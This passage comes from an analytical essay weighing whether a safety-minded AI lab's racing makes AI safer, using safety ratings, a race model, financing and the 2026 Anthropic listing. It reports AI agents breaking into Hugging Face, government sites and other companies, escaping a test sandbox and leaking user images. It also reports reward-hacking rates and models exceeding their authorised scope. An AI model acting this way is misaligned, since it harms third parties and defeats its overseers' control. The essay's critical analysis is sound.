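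The widest gaps are between the leaders and companies that are less likely to win. In the effort model, the harm from a rival's win adds to Alder's effort in proportion to the rival's speed, so a very careless but slow competitor may add less to that effort than a fast one that is almost as careful as Alder. If the real race is between Anthropic and either OpenAI or Google, as the commentators cited at the start believe, the relevant gap is roughly half a point on a 4.3-point scale.

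The differences can also change quickly. Seven months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had both received a C+, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). OpenAI has since missed that grade by 0.02 points, while xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh and Meta has risen from sixth to fourth. Changes in the panel and the indicators may explain some of this, and xAI did not answer the latest survey. But a lab that races for years because of a rival's poor conduct may find that the rival's conduct has improved or that its own has got worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasises the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause.

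### Judges who disagree

Other raters put the companies in a different order. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard on catastrophic risks, gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17% in July 2025, which put Google ahead of OpenAI. Google also scored higher than Anthropic on planning and on preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers. These scores are more than a year old and are a poor guide to the companies today, but they show how much the order depends on what a judge counts.

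Tests of the models themselves sometimes show much larger gaps. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that it cost over a hundred times more to defeat the safeguards against dangerous misuse on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than on the weakest model from Google or xAI.

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. One result concerns reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. However, two newer Google models did best in a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the content that a model reads. They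 failed 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models came close behind.

Some judges also have ties to the companies they assess. Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The Future of Life Institute has a different interest because it campaigns on AI policy. The indicators in its index include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety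 Measures, Report Warns*.

The ratings are also less independent than they look. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that had judged the companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria, as described in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The institute also used AI Lab Watch's records of the labs' safety research. When these judges agree that Anthropic leads, they are partly relying on the same evidence and the same idea of good practice.

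### What outsiders can't grade

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It didn't grade how well the labs protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish this. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside.

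These gaps matter for the founders' argument because whoever builds the first extremely powerful AI may have to decide within weeks whether to release it, with competitors close behind. A company's published policies are some evidence of what it would do, but its leaders can rewrite them. The founders also expected their own good intentions to matter at that moment, and the grades don't measure intentions.

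Reviewers' discretion can also lead them to treat companies unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. This probably lowered Anthropic's grade for current harms relative to the others. Such choices can noticeably change an advantage of only half a point.

### The break-ins of 2026

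The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it does not include the most serious test so far of whether the labs could control their own systems. On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Other companies then searched their own systems. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found that its agents had also escaped from a testing space that was supposed to be isolated, and that Google and Meta then made similar disclosures. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) confirms that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into companies.

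OpenAI has the longest known list of incidents. Reuters counted more than 15 involving its systems that became public within two months. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI agents had entered a government health data portal in June, and the company later apologised for breaches of Australian government websites. Its agents also accessed public information on two American agencies' websites, though OpenAI found no evidence of a security breach there. In another incident, its agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Sam Altman considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe.

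OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations differ, but both involve models that went further than their developers intended during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence that its models had bad goals, but it later backed away from the letter, according to Mowshowitz. Hindustan Times gives no comparable detail about Google or Meta, so their incidents are little help in ranking them.

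OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face incident, which prompted the others to look for problems of their own. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in September OpenAI also began to publish regular reports of unexpected model behaviour, starting with six cases. But outside researchers and Albanese revealed some of OpenAI's other incidents.

The number of known incidents is a poor measure of carelessness, because a company will have more of them if it runs more agents, searches harder or publishes more of what it finds. A company with none may be safe, or may not have looked. OpenAI's longer list is some evidence of weaker control, especially since it includes incidents involving government systems. But agents from the highest-rated of the nine labs also broke into other companies, so being the most careful was not enough to prevent this.

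The index's reviewers had already complained that the labs paid too little attention to the risks of using new models internally before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders finished some tests after its staff were already using the models widely. It drew criticism for this partly because it had disclosed more than the others.

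### How much of the computing power goes to safety

How a lab divides its computing might be a better guide to its priorities than its policies are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. For research done by AI, the safety share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classified as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally.

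One week of data from one company is weak evidence, and computing power is an imperfect measure. Anthropic points out in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that some safety research depends more on people than on machines. The company suggests that other labs publish similar measurements, but admits there is no standard method. Until several labs use the same method, a rival that reported 4% or 10% might differ from Anthropic only in how it defines safety work.

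Anthropic also writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated on pacing. This suggests that competition partly determines how Anthropic divides its computing power, so the 6% reflects competitive pressure as well as how much the company cares about safety.

### Why a lab may overrate the gap

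A lab knows the reasons for its own actions but mostly sees only the results of its rivals' actions. Anthropic's staff knew how they had set up the tests in which Claude broke into other companies, and the letter to Congress treated the break-ins as a configuration mistake. People at another lab would have known mainly that Claude had broken in. A lab can therefore easily see its own failures as accidents and its rivals' as signs of bad character.

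An insider and an outsider can judge the same company very differently, as in a late 2026 exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which Mowshowitz reprints. Calvin's complaints included the letter, deals for $500 billion of computing power, weaker commitments to slow down, and a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei admitted some mistakes but answered with a longer list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's complaints. For example, it had kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot, but suspected that other considerations had forced it to make several of these sacrifices.

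Altman could draw up a similar list for OpenAI. His company has paused training of its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay reliably within its authorised scope. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety. OpenAI may have had other motives too, but so may Anthropic. If each chief executive credits his own company's sacrifices and suspects ulterior motives behind his rival's, each will conclude that his own lab is the careful one.

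The people who make this judgement also gain from it. The belief that the lab is especially careful helps it recruit, as OpenAI's founders discovered, and lets employees feel that well-paid work on a dangerous technology is responsible. Investors also benefit. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told the Associated Press that the largest labs could shut out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and partners. The belief may still be sincere, because people find it easy to believe what benefits them.

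People who think badly of a lab tend to leave it or never join. Amodei's group left OpenAI, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". The employees who remain will on average trust their leaders more than the people who left did. Even if most people judge the existing labs fairly, the founders of a new one will often be the people who judged them most harshly.

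Several companies can hold a flattering view of themselves at once. When the Los Angeles Times asked about the previous index, OpenAI replied that safety was "core to how we build and deploy AI", and Google DeepMind described its approach as rigorous and science-led. Although neither claimed to be the safest, their replies didn't suggest that either thought it should leave the race to a more careful company. Labs may misjudge even their own models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model's awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

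These are reasons to suspect a bias, but they don't prove that any particular lab has one. Anthropic's staff can point to their company's overall grade, the highest in the index. However, an outside panel put Anthropic only slightly ahead of OpenAI, and that small lead is weak support for treating an OpenAI victory as a disaster.

### When both labs make the mistake

Suppose that Alder and Cedar are in fact equally careful, but each believes that the other's victory would do great harm. Each works harder to prevent it, and harder still when the other speeds up. In the effort model, if each lab fears the other's victory as much as it values the profit of winning, the breakthrough comes about a year sooner and neither lab is more likely to win. Both labs spend more to go faster and lose a year of preparation, all to prevent a harm that did not exist.

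The labs may never discover the error. The winner never sees how the other lab would have behaved, so it can go on believing that it saved the world from a reckless competitor. The mistake may even grow during the race, which the model leaves out because it treats the feared harm as fixed. A frightened lab buys more chips and releases products sooner, as a reckless lab would, so Cedar may take Alder's hurry as proof that Alder can't be trusted.

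Independent inspectors could interrupt this process by telling each lab how the other actually behaves. Anthropic plans to take in embedded evaluators from several organisations (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). By early December OpenAI had announced that it would allow them in at least some form (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). The SI Force, the White House's new body for superintelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). But Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal centre that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards. Rivals have little reason to trust audits done to standards that the audited company wrote.

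### A small difference with enormous stakes

A lab could accept all this and reply that even a tiny difference in safety is worth competing over. Suppose a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, and Alder's AI is one percentage point less likely to cause it than Cedar's. If Alder won instead of Cedar, that would save 80 million lives on average, which would seem to justify spending a few hundred billion dollars on computing power.

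This is a good argument for spending money but a weaker one for speed, because hurrying may itself make a disaster more likely. In the effort model, when only Alder fears its rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59% and the average wait falls by about seven months. With a safety difference of one percentage point, Alder's better chance of winning lowers the risk of disaster by 0.09 percentage points. If losing seven months of safety work raises each lab's risk by more than that, Alder has made a disaster more likely. The eight billion lives at stake multiply both effects equally, so larger stakes don't change which effect is bigger.

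A larger difference in safety changes the conclusion. If Alder's AI were 20 points safer than Cedar's, the same increase in its chance of winning would lower the risk by 1.8 points, and the lost months would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh that.

Alder also needs to know that it is the safer lab. If it sees a 60% chance that it is one point safer and a 40% chance that it is one point more dangerous, the expected difference falls from one point to 0.2. Such doubt is reasonable for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose safety ranking changes with the judge and the test. And if Cedar makes the same argument about itself and also competes harder, Alder loses its better chance of winning, and the only effect left is the shorter wait.

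The reply therefore works best against a rival that many independent judges rate far lower and that has a real chance of winning. Of the American companies, xAI comes closest. It failed the index and did badly in both FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests, but Pejic considers its owner, SpaceX, well behind the leaders.

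## What staying at the frontier requires

A lab can influence who wins the AI race only if it stays close enough to win. That takes computing power, which takes capital. Investors supply capital when they expect revenue. Customers pay for the best models available, so a lab has to replace its models every few months. People who join the race for moral reasons therefore soon also have commercial reasons to keep up.

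### OpenAI's search for capital

By 2018 OpenAI's founders had decided that matching Google would take billions of dollars. Donors had promised $1 billion in 2015 but, by the company's account, gave only about $130 million. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it said it would need billions for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

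The cap lasted about six years. OpenAI wrote in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024) that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in that much wanted conventional shares. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, while the nonprofit kept control and a stake of about a quarter. A year later OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

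A company whose shareholders can earn uncapped returns has to pursue profit, whatever its founders fear. By taking on such shareholders, OpenAI gave itself a second strong reason to hurry, in addition to the one it started with.

### Anthropic's pitch and the Gulf money

Anthropic raised money from private investors from the start. In early 2023 it told them it would need as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. Central Point News' *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, a repost of TechCrunch's report on the leaked pitch, describes a planned model called Claude-Next that was to be ten times as capable as the best AI of the day and cost $1 billion over eighteen months. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of development.

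A pitch is a sales document, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic thought would attract investors than of what it believed. But Anthropic could have believed the forecast of a permanent lead and also expected it to attract investors. The forecast gives investors reason to think second place may be worthless, and worried founders reason to fear that a careless winner could never be overtaken. As of late 2026 it had not come true, and the leading labs were still passing one another.

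In July 2025, two years after the pitch, Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, despite his earlier warnings against letting authoritarian states control advanced AI. In 2024 the company had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of its shares, according to CNBC. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He conceded that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

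Amodei still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because he thought whoever held the hardware could use it for military power or as leverage. He wanted funding that gave investors no control, but recognised that they gain some soft power when a company hopes they will invest again. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round that September.

The memo is the clearest example in Anthropic's record of the need to stay at the frontier overriding another value. Amodei judged that falling behind would do more harm than taking the money. A founder who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe can justify many compromises this way.

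### What the prospectus shows

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The Los Angeles Times reports that its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net losses were much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half alone, mostly because of an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, so the amount it owed rose as the company became more valuable.

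Anthropic returned to a loss because of its spending on computing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts computing and infrastructure expenses at $10 billion for the quarter, well over half of revenue. Anthropic named $5 billion of capacity secured through short-term commitments as a main cause. Such capacity costs significantly more than capacity bought for several years, but Anthropic paid the extra to have the machines sooner.

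Anthropic's future commitments are far larger. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts them at about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The main deals that Anthropic can't cancel make up roughly $500 billion of that. Several of the largest suppliers are also competitors or shareholders.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties |
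|---|---|---|
| SpaceX.AI | up to $120.5 billion | makes Grok, a rival to Claude |
| Google | $114.5 billion | makes Gemini, a rival to Claude; owns part of Anthropic |
| Amazon | $110 billion | owns part of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI |

Anthropic's payments to SpaceX.AI will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX.AI's AI lab failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Anthropic was founded to keep careless developers from leading, yet it is about to pay one of them about $37 billion a year. The deal may slow SpaceX.AI's own models for now, because chips that run Claude aren't available to train Grok, but SpaceX.AI could later use the money to buy more chips.

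The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of the commitments fall due within twelve months. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $68 billion over a year, so Anthropic could owe all of it to suppliers. To pay its employees as well, it has to keep growing or keep raising money.

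Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money soon. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion of it, as Mowshowitz points out in his reading of the prospectus. This weakens any claim that a lack of money forces Anthropic to race. The pressure comes from its purchase commitments, most of which it made because it expected to need the computing power to stay in front.

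### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 the company had aimed for, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the listing the biggest in history. Anthropic sold 956 million shares in the offering, and its seven founders sold 23 million of their own. Including $26 billion of shares sold privately, the company raised about $105 billion before fees.

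The buyers in the private placement included AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make AI chips or rent out computers that use them. Some of their money will come back as orders from Anthropic. These companies profit from a faster race whoever wins it, so they have little reason to want Anthropic to slow down.

Shareholders can't vote Anthropic's leaders out for being too cautious. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders hold it through a company they own. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. On paper, this gives Anthropic more freedom to put safety before profit than most listed companies have.

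Financial pressures can also influence the founders, even if nobody outvotes them. Anthropic must pay its suppliers even if it leaves their machines idle, and Amodei told CNBC on the day of the listing that he would also like to borrow, which would add interest to the fixed costs. Much of the staff's wealth now depends on the share price. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) predicts that the listing will create thousands of millionaires on paper.

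The listing also seems to have hurried OpenAI. Two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI was moving quickly to secure investors before Anthropic went public, The Paypers reports. One of them said OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models and signalled that it might cut them again. Two companies raising money from the same investors have good commercial reasons to act this way, so the episode shows only that Anthropic's fundraising affects how fast OpenAI moves, whatever Anthropic's motive.

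### Why revenue depends on releases

Most of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from businesses that built its models into their own products, Amodei told Big Technology (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). These customers can switch when a competitor's model is better. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many of them have no long-term contract and may stop spending at any time, and its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

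Anthropic's revenue grew by only 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by about 145% in the second. The slowdown may show what a company loses by falling behind. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to Anthropic's models, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to recover because Opus 5.5, released in late September, was again clearly the best model available. He also mentions that customers may use less AI in the summer, and very fast growth tends to slow anyway, so one quarter can't establish how much the models mattered.

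A company with $69.8 billion of bills due in a year would take a big risk by slowing down alone. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* notes that Anthropic released what it described as its most powerful model ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. The release didn't strictly contradict his call, since he wanted the labs to slow down together. But Anthropic's revenue depended on that release, and it would have lost customers to OpenAI if it alone had held back.

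### Using AI to build AI

According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't measure research progress, because people still choose what to try and judge the results. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan. In his paraphrase, Anthropic claims that its business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

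That warning concerns Anthropic's profit rather than the world. A company has to tell investors in its prospectus how they might lose money, so Anthropic would have put the point this way even if it privately feared something much worse. The passage is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic fears a rival's victory. It does show that the company has told its new owners to expect it to pursue self-improvement, and that it treats being late as a threat to the firm.

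Anthropic also warns that a model that helps build its successor might pass on flaws that are hard to detect or repair, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company says new models might also arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place. In that case, the step Anthropic says it needs to keep up would leave less time for the safety work that justified keeping up.

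The company answers with its old argument that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, from 2023, describes researchers making a deceptive version of Claude to learn whether ordinary training would remove the deception. But such work doesn't require selling the model to the public or releasing it before anyone else does.

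### The releases of 2022

Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. These two decisions are the best available evidence on whether a safety-motivated newcomer speeds up other AI companies.

There is strong evidence that Anthropic had a usable chatbot and kept it from the public. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which its researchers published in April 2022, describes such an assistant in detail, months before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's 2023 essay on its core views dates the first version of Claude to that spring. The evidence about motive is weaker because it comes from Anthropic. Avoiding a race is a plausible reason, but a company barely a year old may also have had no product ready to sell. Central Point News reports that about fifteen partners had early access to Claude in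 a closed test late in 2022, so Anthropic was already preparing to sell it.

There is moderately good evidence that fear of competition hastened ChatGPT's release. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023, but that in mid-November 2022 executives told surprised staff to release a chatbot within weeks using an older model. People with knowledge of the company told Roose that some executives worried about rivals getting a chatbot out first. Nine months later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described in The Atlantic rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing its own chatbot.

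The two separate reports agree that OpenAI was in a hurry, but both rely on unnamed insiders, and only the second names Anthropic. Roose's sources also gave another reason, that user feedback would help OpenAI improve GPT-4. The launch would probably have come within a few months anyway, since the underlying technology was ready and GPT-4 appeared in March 2023.

If the reports are right, OpenAI seems to have released ChatGPT partly because it expected Anthropic not to wait. Labs respond to what they think their rivals will do, and OpenAI had no reliable way of knowing that Anthropic was holding back to avoid a race. By holding back privately, Anthropic lost first place without making OpenAI any less anxious.

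On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Amodei argued that Anthropic had not caused the previous winter's acceleration and had acted to stay at the frontier only after others changed the situation. He thought Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. This defense is fair about ChatGPT's public launch, because ChatGPT's success, not Claude, alarmed Google, but it leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's existence had helped to bring that launch forward.

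The departure of Amodei's group, which included people who had led the work on GPT-3, may also have slowed OpenAI, though nobody has measured this. On the available evidence, Anthropic probably brought forward the release of public chatbots by weeks or a few months, and its effect on the underlying research is unknown. By 2026 its influence on the pace of development was much larger, because it was competing with OpenAI for the same chips, customers and investors.

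### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

In Anthropic's early years, many people interested in AI safety believed it would stay slightly behind the most capable public models. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed competing models on most of the common benchmarks. Some of those people accused the company of breaking a promise.

Their evidence came from Anthropic's public record and from private conversations. Anthropic had written in its 2023 essay that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not wish to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had also held back the first Claude. According to posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the early investor Dustin Moskovitz had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully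 advance the frontier with a release.

The main point in the company's favour is that the essay contains no promise. It describes one past decision and some aims, which a company can change. The leaked pitch shows that within weeks of the essay, Anthropic was proposing to build a model ten times as capable as anything then available. Nobody who saw both documents could have thought the company meant to stay behind for good.

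The pitch is also awkward for Anthropic because investors heard about an unassailable lead, while the safety community read an essay describing a company reluctant to accelerate the field. Both descriptions could be sincere, since Anthropic might have planned to train such a model without being first to release it. But people deciding whether to join or endorse the company had no access to the pitch.

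The written record supports the claim that Anthropic had a policy of restraint and gave it up, but not that it broke a public commitment. The evidence on whether Amodei made a private commitment comes from people's recollections of conversations. He now openly accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

### What a lead buys

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. It counts 17 changes at the top between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Dividing the whole period by 17 also gives an average of roughly seven weeks, which would be higher if there had been a few very long stays.

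A careful lab could use such a lead to test its new model for seven more weeks and release it just as a rival caught up. That would be useful, but Anthropic's delays have been much longer. It kept its Mythos-class models from general release for about four months in 2026, and held the first Claude back from the public for more than half a year. A typical lead would have covered less than half of either delay.

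The lab could instead use up its lead gradually over a year. Suppose that 6% of its research computing goes to safety, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, and that progress is proportional to the other 94%. If the lab accepts losing seven weeks of progress in a year, it can cut that 94% to about 81% and give safety the remaining 19%. A lab with a seven-week lead could therefore roughly triple its safety computing for a year, after which it would be level with its rival. This calculation is rough, since safety work also needs people, who take longer to find than computing time. But it suggests that even a short lead could allow a good deal of safety work, if the lab chose to use it that way.

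A lab can use each lead only once, and it doesn't know how long one will last. A lab that planned on seven weeks and got three would lose its lead about a month early, with customers free to leave and suppliers still to pay. The index ranks models rather than companies, so a company that replaces its own model at the top keeps its lead for longer than either model's stay there. A company with a strong unreleased model may also be further ahead than the public scores indicate.

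The extra weeks also have to be weighed against the time lost by competing. In the race model, the breakthrough arrived about seven months sooner when one lab came to fear its rival. The model's inputs were invented, and no one knows the true figure for Anthropic or OpenAI. But if a lab brought powerful AI forward by seven months to win a seven-week lead, the world would have far less time to prepare, even if the lab spent the whole lead on safety.

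Anthropic could reply that weeks near the end of the race are worth more than months at the beginning, because by then researchers can study the system they are worried about. That may be true, and it is the best reason to want a lead. But the lab would have to stop and use those weeks when its newest model is its main source of revenue, it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and a competitor is close behind.

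## Whether a leading lab makes its rivals more careful

A seven-week lead gives a lab little time for its own safety work, but being at the frontier may do more for safety if it makes other labs more careful. The second half of Anthropic's case is that if rivals copy its precautions, the world becomes safer even when one of them finishes first.

### Influence without winning

Amodei's race to the top relies on "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices through the industry. A lab can help spread them without finishing first, and the more its rivals adopt them, the less it matters which lab wins.

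A modest change in a rival's conduct can do as much good as a large increase in a lab's own effort. In the earlier example with a safety gap of 20 percentage points between Alder and Cedar, Alder lowered the risk of disaster by 1.8 points by racing harder, but it also brought the breakthrough forward by seven months. If Alder instead kept its old speed, Cedar would win half the time, so getting Cedar to copy enough of Alder's precautions to close 3.6 points of the gap would lower the risk by the same 1.8 points without bringing the breakthrough forward.

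A lab that competes because it worries about how its rivals behave should also compete less hard as they follow its example. But Anthropic says rivals were copying it during years when its spending grew enormously. Its need for revenue or a fear of who would control AI could explain the increase.

### Recruits, customers, methods and laws

Amodei describes recruiting in the most detail. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, since labs pay heavily for researchers and don't like losing them. The request also suggests some sincerity, because Anthropic loses a recruiting advantage whenever a competitor copies the practice. But Amodei calls the practice only "X"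 and names no company that changed. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

Recruiting also has a drawback that Amodei doesn't mention. Researchers who choose Anthropic for its precautions are no longer at OpenAI or Google to argue for the same precautions there. His own group's departure from OpenAI had this effect.

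Amodei writes only that a similar process sometimes works with customers, and his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, contains evidence against it. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Customers tend to reward precautions that protect themselves. They will pay for a model that resists hackers, for example, because a break-in would hurt them. But the victims of a biological weapon would mostly be other people, and customers may punish a lab for precautions that protect everyone else.

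In the same reply, Amodei says that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, even when they operate through other countries. As far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company with this rule. A competitor that copied it would lose revenue, including what it could earn from the customers Anthropic turns away.

A lab's published methods can spread to rivals without any pressure from recruits or customers. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had published all its work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally and why they behave as they do, although this had no commercial value for about four years. OpenAI now wants such work too. Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* how OpenAI brought in researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to monitor and debug its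 training runs, and relays a report that it had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. But debugging tools are useful to any lab, so OpenAI might have wanted them even without Anthropic's papers.

By following a rule voluntarily, a lab can also show lawmakers that other companies could follow it. Laws matter most for companies that wouldn't copy a good example. Amodei claims that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

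However, a lab with influence over lawmakers may use it to weaken rules. Calvin complained that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and in November he argued that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states may add to. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate framework, which he considers weaker than its main safety policy, to comply with laws like SB 53. Experts quoted by the Associated Press thought Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

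### The spread of written safety policies

Amodei's best-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It promises not to release a model with such an ability until strong enough safeguards are in place.

Other companies did adopt similar policies, but more slowly than Amodei suggested when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that they "all followed suit" within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to produce similar documents. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025.

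The order of publication doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the other labs to act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped Anthropic develop its policy and publicly urged other labs to adopt one. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google would probably have written something similar within a year or two even without Anthropic. Anthropic gave them a template and may have led them to act sooner. Its example also made it harder for a competitor to claim that no commercial lab could accept such a policy.

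A rival can copy a policy without taking on much of a burden. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024), Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned that even companies that took safety seriously could be tempted to cut their tests short. Without hard constraints, he said, they could easily persuade themselves that they had to do so to stay in the race.

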